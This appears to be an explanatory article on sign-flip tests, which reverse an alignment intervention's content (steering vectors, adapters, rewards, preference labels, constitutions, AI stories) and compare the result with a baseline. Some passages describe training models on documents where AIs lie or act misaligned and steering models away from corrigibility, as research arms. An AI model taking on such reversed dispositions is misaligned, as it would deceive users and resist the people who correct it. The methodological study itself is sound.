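# Sign-flip tests: does an alignment intervention depend on its stated content?

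## What is flipped, and what the flip is meant to show

Developers can change a large language model's behavior in many ways, and each usually comes with an explanation of why it works. For example, they can train the model on stories about AI systems that behave honestly. If the model is more honest afterwards, the obvious explanation is that it learned honesty from the stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training of this sort at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The rationale is that a model forms its expectations of AI characters partly from science fiction, where they often behave badly, and that training on many stories about AIs behaving admirably should shift those expectations.

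Suppose someone rewrites the stories so that the AI lies, keeps their number, length and style the same, and trains a second copy of the model on them in the same way. If the honest stories worked through their content, the second copy should become less honest. But it might hardly change, or it might become more honest too. In that last case, the cause has to be something both sets of stories share. Perhaps any extra training on careful prose about AI makes the model more honest, or perhaps raising the subject of honesty is enough, however the story ends.

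That experiment is a sign-flip test. An *intervention* is anything people do to a model to change its behaviour, and its *stated content* is what they take it to convey, such as "honesty" or "refuse harmful requests". A sign-flip test reverses the stated content, holds the rest fixed, and compares both versions with a *baseline*, the same model without the intervention. The name is not an established one in this literature, and researchers ran most of the experiments that fit it for other purposes. (The sign-flip permutation test of statistics, which reverses the signs of paired differences in existing data to see how unusual their average is, is a different thing, although alignment papers such as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) use it too.)

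The test means little without the baseline, because the same gap between the two copies can come from different effects. Suppose the copy with the honest stories lies in 10% of cases and the copy with the dishonest stories in 30%, a gap of 20 points. If the baseline lies in 20%, both versions moved the behaviour equally far in opposite directions, which is a *symmetric reversal*. If the baseline lies in 30%, only the honest stories changed the behaviour, which is a *one-sided effect*. If the baseline lies in 40%, both sets of stories reduced lying, which is a *same-direction effect*.

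### The interventions

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, that represent the context so far. A *steering vector* is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers add it to the activations while the model writes to make some behaviour more or less likely, without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

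The usual way to find such a vector is to collect contrasting examples. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives "Love" against "Hate" and "Truthful" against "Deceptive" as typical pairs of prompts. A more robust recipe takes many questions and ends each one twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the contrary answer. Write *h*⁺ for the activations on a positive example and *h*⁻ for those on its negative partner. The steering vector is then the average difference over *N* pairs:

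*v* = (1/*N*) · Σ (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that no constant shift brings the negative examples closer to their positive partners, in mean squared error, than *v* does. To use the vector, researchers replace *h* with *h* + *a*·*v* at a chosen layer. The size of *a* sets the strength of the push, and a positive *a* pushes towards the positive examples while a negative *a* pushes away from them. Setting *a* = 0 gives the baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes such a run as a control, partly to catch differences caused by the software setup rather than steering.

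A *low-rank adapter* also adds to the model's internal numbers, but training produces it. The developer freezes the original weights and adds two small trainable matrices, *A* and *B*, alongside a large one. For an input *x*, the layer then outputs *h* + *BAx* instead of *h*. The adapter's push therefore depends on the input, unlike a steering vector's, which has the same direction for every text.

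In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes a whole answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a single number (the *reward*), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a program that runs tests on code, another language model acting as judge, or a model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the preference version in three steps: training a model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, then training the first model to score highly on the reward model. A penalty normally keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

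Those preferences mostly come as *preference pairs*, two answers to one prompt, with the better labeled "chosen" and the worse "rejected". Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. The best-known method for this, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so both probabilities may fall during training as long as the rejected answer's falls further.

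A *constitution* is a written document of principles that developers train or prompt a model to follow. (OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec.) The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used only about ten principles, in plain English. Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is far longer and states that "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior". A flip can test this kind of claim, but what the flip would change depends on how the document reaches the model, which can happen in three ways.

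The simplest way to give a model principles is to put them in the prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers with a principle in the prompt, then trained on the rewritten answers.

A constitution can also serve as the standard for an AI judge. In the second half of their method, Bai and colleagues showed a model two answers and asked which was better according to a principle. They turned its choices into preference pairs and the pairs into a reward, so the model in training never has to see the constitution.

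The developer can also turn the constitution into training text. Kutasov and colleagues had language models write many documents and stories about the constitution, or about AIs that live up to it, and trained on these as if they were ordinary text. This is called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. When it happens between general pretraining and the later training that makes a model an assistant, it is part of *midtraining*. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup, training the model on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining.

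Reversing a principle therefore changes the instruction when the principle is in a prompt, the winning answers when a judge applies it, and the description of what AIs are like when it is in training text. Some developers combine all three routes. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open model from OpenAI on documents about a constitution, then on answers the model had written with the constitution in its prompt, then with rewards from a judge that checked answers against it. Reversing the constitution at the start of that pipeline would reverse all three stages together, so the result would not show which of them mattered.

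### Four operations that people call inversion

"Reverse the stated content" can mean several quite different things in practice.

*Arithmetic negation* multiplies a quantity by minus one. For a steering vector, this means replacing *h* + *a*·*v* with *h* − *a*·*v* at the same layer and strength. Swapping the positive and negative examples and recomputing the vector gives the same result, because the average of *h*⁻ − *h*⁺ is −*v*. Im and Li expect that if adding a vector is effective, subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

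One way to get the flip wrong is to change the strength along with the sign. When Im and Li compare steering methods, they pick the best multiplier for positive steering from values between 0.5 and 3, and separately pick the best one for negative steering from values between −0.5 and −3. That is sensible for finding out which method works best, but the two runs may then differ in strength as well as direction. Another problem arises with methods that use the main axis of variation among the differences (the first principal component) instead of their average. The mathematics doesn't favour either end of the axis, so the researcher has to decide which end counts as "honest" before flipping the sign.

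The flip also has to negate the right quantity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, point out that negating every number in a low-rank adapter has no effect, because (−*B*)(−*A*) = *BA*. They negate only *B*, which reverses the change that the adapter makes to *h*. They also treat adapters that multiply activations by a trained vector *l*, where *l* = 1 means no change. To negate one of these, they replace *l* with 2 − *l*, which turns a 10% increase into a 10% decrease. Using −*l* would reverse the sign of the activations themselves.

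A reward is a number, so it too has an exact negative. But a reward often has several parts, say one for safety and one for clear writing, and negating the sum also rewards the model for writing badly. A cleaner test negates only the safety part. The penalty for drifting from the starting model should also keep its sign, because it isn't part of the content being tested.

With preference pairs, the corresponding flip is to swap the chosen and rejected labels, which is nearly a negation. In DPO, let *u* measure how far training has widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, compared with the starting model. DPO minimises −log σ(*u*), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and after the swap it minimises −log σ(−*u*). The original labels push *u* up with weight σ(−*u*), and the swapped labels push it down with weight σ(*u*). At the start *u* is zero and both weights are one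 half, so the first training steps are exact opposites. After that the models differ, and their later steps need not mirror each other.

The experimenter can reverse the reward exactly, but the model's behavior may not change by an equal and opposite amount. Lambert derives the ideal outcome of training on a reward *r* with a drift penalty of strength β. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time and an unsafe one otherwise, the reward is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, and β is 1. Training raises the odds of a safe answer from 9 to 1 to about 66 to 1, or 98.5%. With the reward negated, the odds fall to about 1.2 to 1, or 55%. The two shifts are the same size in log odds, but the probability of a safe answer rises by 8.5 percentage points in the first case and falls by 35 in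 the second.

*Semantic negation* replaces a text with one that means the opposite, but most texts have more than one opposite. In Khursheed and colleagues' constitution, a rule that tells the model to prefer six listed cheeses to six others is easy to reverse by swapping the lists. A rule that begins "ChatGPT does not help anyone cause serious harm" is harder to reverse, because its opposite could be a model that sets out to help people cause harm, one that helps with anything without caring whether it causes harm, or one that helps only when somebody insists. There's no reason to expect these models to behave alike. Stories are harder still, because a story in which an AI lies and comes to regret it has the opposite plot from a story about an honest AI but much the same moral.

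Tice and colleagues started from 2,671 test questions, each of which offers an AI an aligned action (roughly, what its developers would want) and a misaligned one. For each question, they had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one, with reasons for avoiding the alternative. This design matches the two sets closely, but it doesn't ensure that they are equally vivid or equally believable to a model already trained on much of the internet.

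*Removal* sets a component to zero. It can be less exact than negation, because zero is not always neutral. For vectors, removal means deleting from the activations whatever lies along a given direction (the best-known case is the refusal direction, the steering vector that separates harmful from harmless requests). If a model's activations normally sit well to one side of zero along that direction, deleting the component pushes them toward the other side. Text has no zero, so something has to fill the gap that removal leaves. Tice and colleagues filtered discussion of AI out of their training data, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and filled the space by repeating some of the remaining documents. Their filter caught AI discourse in general as well as portrayals of AI as villainous, so it produces a model that has read little about AI of any kind, rather than one that has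 read only good things about it.

*Replacement* substitutes different content in the same form. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained some models on documents about dispatchers in an invented shipping world who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. This is not a flip, because profit is a rival to the charter rather than its opposite. A dispatcher following the opposite of the charter would pick a crew *because* it broke the rules, while one who cares about profit will pick the crew the charter favours whenever that crew is also the cheapest. A third group of models got the same amount of unrelated text. This is a step towards a *matched control*, which keeps the intervention's size, format and procedure but removes its stated content. The unrelated text matches only in quantity, since it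 came from an ordinary pretraining collection and the dispatcher documents were synthetic.

Of the four, only arithmetic negation is exactly defined. Once the experimenter has fixed the quantity, it has only one negative, and negating twice gives back the original. If one person rewrites a constitution into its opposite and a colleague reverses the result, they will end up with a different constitution. Removal can't be undone without a copy of what was removed, and the experimenter has to choose what to leave in its place. Replacement has no fixed target. A flipped text may therefore fail to reverse a behaviour because it was the wrong opposite, whereas an experimenter who negates a vector can be sure that the vector was reversed.

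## Three views of what a flip can prove

There are broadly three views of what a sign-flip test proves, even when researchers agree on its result. On the *content view*, a reversal is good evidence that the stated content causes the effect. On the *elicitation view*, many interventions mainly draw out what a model already has, or make a topic salient, so their content matters less than their designers think. On the *sceptical view*, a flip alone proves little, because flipping an intervention's sign does not necessarily produce its opposite. These views are not organised camps, and someone could sensibly hold one about steering vectors and another about training documents.

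### The content view

Suppose researchers add a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the model becomes more sycophantic. The vector's content may be the reason, but pushing a model's activations in any direction disturbs its answers, and that disturbance alone might have caused the change. The flip helps separate these explanations because −*v* is as long as *v* and is added at the same layer in the same way. A disturbance that depends only on the vector's size would move sycophancy in the same direction under both signs. If sycophancy rises under one sign and falls under the other, something that changes with the sign must be responsible, and the content is the obvious candidate. The same reasoning applies to two sets of stories that share their length, style and training procedure.

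This argument fits a well-known account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the idea that if *C* causes *E*, then changing *C* in the right way should change *E*. The philosopher James Woodward spelled out what counts as the right way. Let *X* be the supposed cause and *Y* the effect. An intervention on *X* must

- take full control of *X*, so that nothing else sets its value;
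- not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*;
- not itself result from something that affects *Y* by another route;
- leave *Y*'s other causes as they were.

The second condition rules out placebo effects. For example, patients given a drug that does nothing may recover faster because they are being treated. Giving the drug affects their recovery, but the drug itself isn't the cause.

Comparing the honest stories only with the baseline has the same weakness. Comparing them with the dishonest stories is more like comparing two pills that differ only in their active ingredient.

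Woodward measures a causal effect as the difference between the values *Y* would take at two settings of *X*, with the background fixed. By that standard, content can matter without a reversal. If honest stories cut lying from 40% to 10% and dishonest ones cut it from 40% to 30%, both reduce lying, but the content accounts for the 20-point difference. A reversal also shows that the content determines whether the behaviour increases or decreases.

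Some steering researchers judge a vector partly by whether it can steer behaviour in both directions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used this criterion to choose the layer to steer. For seven behaviours in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj added each candidate layer's largest increase under positive steering to its largest decrease under negative steering, and used the layer with the highest total. On new two-choice questions, the vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction.

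Raj also tried three substitutes for the learned vectors: random vectors of the same length, random vectors scaled to disturb the model's answers on unrelated prompts by the same amount, and vectors computed from the original examples after randomly swapping the positive and negative answers in about half of the pairs. All three had average effects near zero, so unlike the learned vectors, they had no reliable tendency to push the model in the intended direction. Individual substitutes could still have had an effect, since pushes in opposite directions cancel in the average. The shuffled pairs are the best evidence for the content view because they keep the examples and the arithmetic and remove only the link between each answer and its label.

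### The elicitation view

An intervention can cause a behaviour without specifying it. Biologists draw a similar distinction between permissive and instructive causes. A single protein can set off the growth of an entire body part, but biologists call it a permissive cause because it works like a switch. In *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, Calcott (2017) takes up Woodward's idea that the difference lies in specificity, one of three features of causes that Woodward (2009) examines in *Causation in Biology*.

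On the elicitation view, many interventions on language models are permissive in this sense. A model has already been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, and a prompt, a reward or a set of stories may only need to elicit what it learned. If so, a different text on the same topic might work as well, even one with the opposite message. Researchers can test this by destroying or replacing the content and checking whether the effect remains.

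The method behind such experiments comes from image recognition, where a saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depended on the model at all. In one test they replaced the model's trained weights with random ones. In another they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new model until it had memorised the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained model. Two methods (plain gradients and GradCAM) produced clearly different maps, as they should. Two others (Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM) produced much the same maps when the weights were random. Their maps had looked convincing because they outlined the object in the picture, much as an edge detector does without using any trained model.

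These tests used randomisations rather than flips, but they established the rule that an explanation is not valid if it stays the same after the thing it supposedly explains has been destroyed. The rule needs to be applied with care, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. When a picture contains several objects and only one of them determines the label, Guided Backpropagation passes too.

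Webson and Pavlick (2021) applied similar reasoning to prompts in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two sentences. Some gave a proper instruction ("Are we justified in saying that…"), some a misleading one ("is this a sports news?"), and some an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock. Others added no words. They trained models on up to 256 examples with each template, except GPT-3, which saw its examples in the prompt.

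Models learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Misleading templates gave mixed results, and templates without added words did far worse. The model T0++ scored 78% without any examples when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical.

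Webson and Pavlick also tested a true flip in the same study, training models to answer "no" when the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" when it didn't. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of one model, ALBERT, was 22.2 points lower than with the normal answers. So the models were sensitive to the meaning of the answer words but largely indifferent to whether the instruction was relevant. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that a model could understand an instruction and still not benefit from it, either because the task is too hard or because the model ignores the instruction. They doubt that the models ignored the prompts, since some kinds of template did consistently worse than others.

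Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, studied *in-context learning*, in which a model reads a few solved examples in its prompt and then answers a new question, with no change to its weights. They tested six language models, each with two ways of extracting an answer, on up to 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. Random labels are still right some of the time, so the team also tested labels that were always wrong, which amounts to a flip when there are only two options. For one model, GPT-J, wrong labels kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice tasks. On classification, they lowered its performance by nearly 10 points but still beat having no examples, which is a same-direction effect in the terms used here.

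Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, but had little effect when it predicted the text from the label. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to lay them out.

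The strongest reply came from experiments on larger models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the example labels and scored the answers against the true ones. On a two-option task, accuracy holds steady if a model ignores the flips and drops below 50% if it follows them. Small models' accuracy stayed roughly flat. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, and would have fallen to 9.7% if it had followed the flips perfectly. The GPT-3 models, including the 175-billion-parameter one, fell only to about chance, so Wei and colleagues grouped them with the small models. GPT-3 was also the largest model that Min and colleagues used, which helps reconcile the two studies.

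Wei and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions can make it less responsive to a flip. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below chance. This can't always be true, because text-davinci-002 belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

Later results are more mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually made models significantly worse at tasks they could already do. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored answers against the flipped labels instead of the true ones, and found that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters could learn the reversed rule on some tasks, so size is not the only factor.

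Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, included the baseline that a sign-flip test needs. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no examples and with eight:

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |
| Sentiment of reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

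On the reviews, flipped labels reduced the model to guessing, but it didn't adopt the reversed rule. On the question pairs, flipped labels gave most of the benefit of correct ones. The model began there with a score worse than a coin toss, so examples of any kind may have corrected a bad habit in how it answered. (Krishna Kumar also reports that models scored exactly zero on a measure of following the flipped rule, but this measure counts only answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible.)

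So the content of labels affects many models, by an amount that varies with the model and the task. None of these experiments concerned alignment or used a model near the 2026 frontier, but alignment researchers have met similar puzzles. Some models get better at mathematics even when training rewards wrong answers, and OpenAI has suggested that salience explains some effects of training on documents about AI.

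### The sceptical view

A sceptic can accept that the sign matters and still doubt that the label is right. Let *f*(*h*) be the probability that a model answers honestly when its activations are *h*. If *f* is smooth, then for a small strength *a*,

*f*(*h* + *a*·*v*) ≈ *f*(*h*) + *a*·*s* + ½·*a*²·*c*

where *s* is the slope of *f* in the direction of *v* and *c* is its curvature. Changing the sign of *a* reverses the term with the slope and leaves the term with the curvature alone. At low strengths the slope dominates, so almost any vector that affects honesty will show a reversal, including a random one. What a random vector lacks is a reason to push honesty the way the researcher predicted, and it will still do so about half the time. A single reversal in the predicted direction is therefore weak evidence unless it is also much larger than random vectors produce. At high strengths the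 curvature can take over, and both signs may then push the behaviour the same way even if the label is correct.

Raj's vectors show that the result of a sign flip can depend heavily on how behaviour is measured. When the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers, an AI judge scored each behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 at baseline and 2.77 under positive steering, so flipping the sign reversed the effect, though negative steering moved the score about twice as far. Refusal fell from 2.62 at baseline to 2.25 under negative steering, but positive steering didn't raise it (2.51). Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 under both signs. There were only 24 prompts per behaviour for each model, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even so, vectors that worked in both directions on two-choice questions didn't reliably do so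 in free text. They lacked what Woodward calls stability, which a causal relationship has when it continues to hold as background conditions change.

Another objection is that the vector may combine several properties. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes can't recover either one separately. Steering vectors have the same problem. If the honest answers in the contrasting examples are also longer and more hedged, *v* will combine honesty, length and hedging, and −*v* will reverse all three. The flip could then work perfectly even if hedging caused most of the effect.

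Joshi and colleagues argue for modest conclusions, using refusal as an example. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses, researchers may conclude only that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. The result does not establish that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

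Another reason for caution is that a steering vector may detect a concept well without controlling behaviour. It starts out as a detector, since it marks the difference between two kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons why a good detector may have no control. It may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, or the model's later layers may never use the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) recommends using detectors only to generate causal hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports vectors that detect a concept well but push behaviour the opposite way.

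Steering is an intervention, so a successful flip gives the hypothesis more than correlational support. But Sharkey and colleagues want an explanation to make good predictions under several kinds of test, and a flip is only one of them.

A failed flip can also be ambiguous. Adebayo and colleagues could reject a method whose saliency maps stayed the same when the model's weights were randomized, because random weights contain nothing the model has learned. Reversed documents, however, may still share much of their content with the originals. Stories about honest AIs and stories about dishonest AIs both present AI systems as characters who face moral choices. If both sets make a model more honest, the content may be irrelevant, or the rewrite may have kept the part of the content that causes the effect.

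### Where the views part

The views overlap a good deal. A supporter of the content view can accept that some prompts work only as triggers, and a sceptic can accept that Raj's vectors carry something specific. The remaining disagreements are narrower, and experiments can address them.

One question is whether the negative of a vector represents the opposite concept. By construction, *v* points from the average negative example to the average positive one. If a model's activations normally lie between the two averages, adding *v* should move them towards those of honest text, and subtracting it should move them towards those of dishonest text. But suppose the model is already about as honest as the positive examples. Subtracting *v* then moves its activations towards those that ordinary dishonest text produces, while adding *v* pushes them beyond both sets of examples, where nobody knows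 what they represent. The sceptic can therefore expect lopsided results even if the label is right.

People also disagree about whether reversing the sign of a training signal reverses what the model learns. On the content view, a model should learn whatever behavior is rewarded, so negating the reward should teach the opposite. On the elicitation view, training may strengthen habits the model already has, largely regardless of the reward. Some of this is to be expected, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model writes. If a model almost never gives unsafe answers, a reward for them has almost none to strengthen.

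For text, researchers disagree about whether reversed documents teach reversed behaviour. They could, if a model takes them as a description of how AIs act. But if the topic is what matters, or if the model treats the bad examples as warnings, reversed documents could have the same effect as the originals. Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may respond more to what a text says, but those models were reading labels in a prompt, and training on documents may work differently.

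The three views call for different controls. On the content view, the flip is the main control, and the only other one needed is the baseline. The elicitation view requires a neutral version that raises the same topic without taking a side, much as random labels keep an example's format but remove its information. If the neutral version makes a model as honest as the original does, and the flipped version makes it less honest, the reversal shows that bad content can do harm, but not that the good content helped. A sceptic would also want random vectors of the same length, more than one written opposite, and a second way of measuring the behaviour. With Raj's hallucination vectors, for example, only the free-text measurement showed that both signs made hallucination worse.

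## How to measure a reversal

Terms such as "symmetric reversal" and "one-sided effect" suit clear-cut results, but many results fall somewhere in between, and for those it helps to have numbers. Let *y* be any score for the behaviour, such as the percentage of answers that are honest. Each version of the intervention has an effect relative to the baseline:

*D*⁺ = *y*(original) − *y*(baseline)

*D*⁻ = *y*(flipped) − *y*(baseline)

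From these come two more numbers:

*sign-dependent part* = (*D*⁺ − *D*⁻)/2

*sign-independent part* = (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻)/2

The original's effect is the sign-independent part plus the sign-dependent part, and the flipped version's effect is the sign-independent part minus the sign-dependent part. We use this split to interpret the studies. It isn't standard in the literature, although the arithmetic is the usual way to divide a function into even and odd parts.

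Suppose a model answers honestly 60% of the time, 70% after training on honest stories, and 68% after training on dishonest stories. The effects are 10 and 8 points, so the sign-dependent part is 1 point (half the difference) and the sign-independent part is 9 (the average). This means 9 of the 10 points gained from the honest stories do not depend on what the stories say about honesty. Anyone who compared the honest stories only with the baseline would attribute all 10 points to their content.

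Both parts have sampling error. If each model in the invented example answered its own 500 questions, the standard error would be about 1.5 points on the sign-dependent part and 2.6 on the sign-independent part. The 9-point part would be well established, but the 1-point part could easily be zero. Giving every version the same questions usually shrinks these errors, because the researcher can measure the change on each question. Raj does this and computes a 95% interval by resampling the questions 10,000 times.

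### What goes missing without a baseline

Suppose the researcher never tested the untrained model and knows only the two trained models' results, 70% and 68%. The 2-point gap is twice the sign-dependent part. The sign-independent part cancels out, and the researcher cannot recover it from the two trained models alone.

It is easy to lose the baseline by accident. Raj's first scan for a good layer subtracts the score at strength −1 from the score at +1. The total that decides the final choice of layer is a sum of two changes from the baseline, one under each sign, but the baseline cancels when they are added. A layer with gains of 20 and 0 would therefore beat one with gains of 9 and 9. (Once the layer is fixed, Raj does evaluate each direction separately.)

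A common score for steering vectors has the same property. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line to the average scores, and call its slope the vector's *steerability*. Write *S*(*a*) for the sign-dependent part at strength *a*. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope works out as

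slope = Σ *a*·*S*(*a*) / Σ *a*²

with both sums over the positive strengths only. The sign-independent part has dropped out. A vector that makes a model more honest by the same amount under both signs gets a slope of zero, and so does a vector that does nothing.

The slope is fine for finding vectors that give control in both directions, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds two measures that, unlike the slope, use the unsteered model: the size of the effect, and the share of inputs that steering moves the wrong way. The second is useful because large effects on individual inputs can cancel in the average. For several of the behaviours that Tan and colleagues tested, almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way.

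### What the two parts do not establish

The parts are an arithmetic split and need not correspond to separate mechanisms. For a one-sided effect with *D*⁺ = 10 and *D*⁻ = 0, both parts are 5. The content might contribute 5 points in either direction while the extra training adds another 5, so that the two cancel in the flipped version. Or a single influence might work in only one direction.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods for changing model behaviour. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on tests unrelated to its target. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, so Yang and colleagues infer that the gains depended on the direction rather than being a general effect of small disturbances. That inference is stronger where the gain reversed than where it only vanished, because a general benefit could still account for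 half of a gain that vanished.

A sign-independent part can also appear when the two versions have no influence in common. If honest stories add 10 points through their content and dishonest ones subtract only 4 because they are less believable, the sign-dependent part is 7 and the sign-independent part is 3. The 3 comes entirely from the unequal strength of the two texts. This problem is smaller for vectors because the flip is exact, although a model can still respond more strongly to adding a vector than to subtracting it, or the reverse.

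A phrase like "nine tenths of the gain" only makes sense when the two parts have the same sign. With effects of +2 and −18, the parts are 10 and −8, so neither is a meaningful fraction of the gain of 2.

### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

A percentage cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a rare behaviour has much more room to increase than to decrease. *Log-odds*, defined for a probability *p* as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower bound. Suppose a model shows some behaviour 2% of the time, and an intervention shifts its log-odds by +2 while the flipped version shifts them by −2. The behaviour rises to 13.1% with the intervention and falls to 0.3% with the flipped version. These changes of 11.1 and 1.7 percentage points look one-sided, even though the shifts in log-odds are equal and opposite.

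The table shows the same pair of shifts applied to three baselines. In log-odds, the sign-dependent part is 2 and the sign-independent part is 0 in every row.

| Baseline | After +2 | After −2 | Sign-dependent part (points) | Sign-independent part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.1% | 0.3% | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 38.1 | 0 |
| 84% | 97.5% | 41.5% | 28.0 | −14.5 |

Log-odds may be the natural scale for measuring steering. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Adding a vector along that direction should then shift the log-odds of the matching behaviour in proportion to the vector's strength, whatever the prompt. They tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say things typical of a given character,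 such as a psychopath. At moderate strengths, the probability of answering in character followed the S-shaped curve that a linear shift in log-odds produces. Their formula, which also accounts for examples in the prompt, predicted average behaviour at strengths not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98. If their account is right, flipping a vector's sign should shift the log-odds equally in the opposite direction, even where the percentage changes are unequal.

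Ceilings occur in practice. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two models towards and away from sycophancy. They warn that one of them, Qwen 3 32B, had little room to become more sycophantic because it already chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that steering models towards corrigibility (accepting correction from humans) changed their behaviour less than steering them away from it, because the models were highly corrigible to begin with.

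Log-odds are hard to estimate when a behavior is rare. A model that lies 0.3% of the time will tell about one lie in 300 answers, and if a sample happens to contain none, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity. Two-choice questions avoid this because researchers can read the probability the model gives each answer directly, instead of estimating it from sampled answers.

But those probabilities can change a lot without changing the model's choice. Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen with vectors taken from the model's activations while it played a role. The "Skeptic" vector lowered the average log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 1.82 and the "Judge" vector by 1.70, but the share of sycophantic answers fell by 18.1 points with Skeptic and only 4.4 with Judge. A drop from very confident to fairly confident lowers the log-odds without changing the answer. It's therefore safest to report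 both scales, and to be wary of calling an effect one-sided when only the percentages are asymmetric.

### Why one strength is not enough

For small strengths, the approximation in the previous section gives the two parts. The sign-dependent part is the slope term, *a*·*s*, and the sign-independent part is the curvature term, ½·*a*²·*c*. Doubling the strength doubles the first and quadruples the second. If the parts are 4 and 0.5 at strength 1, they will be about 8 and 2 at strength 2, and 16 and 8 at strength 4. The same vector can therefore look almost symmetric in one study and fairly lopsided in another that uses a greater strength.

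One source of curvature is damage to the model. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove for a simplified language model that weak steering worsens its predictions of ordinary text in proportion to *a*², with no linear term. Intuitively, training has brought the model's prediction error to a minimum, so a small step in either direction increases it. They found the same U-shape around zero in real language models. Any behavioural score that worsens when the text gets worse will therefore include an effect that doesn't depend on the sign of *a*.

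Very strong steering can produce a same-direction effect by breaking the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the output eventually stops depending on the prompt. When Bigelow and colleagues raised the strength far beyond the range where their formula worked, the probability of an in-character answer drifted towards 50%, or chance, under both signs. For a behaviour with a baseline of 10%, reaching 50% would be a rise of 40 points in both cases.

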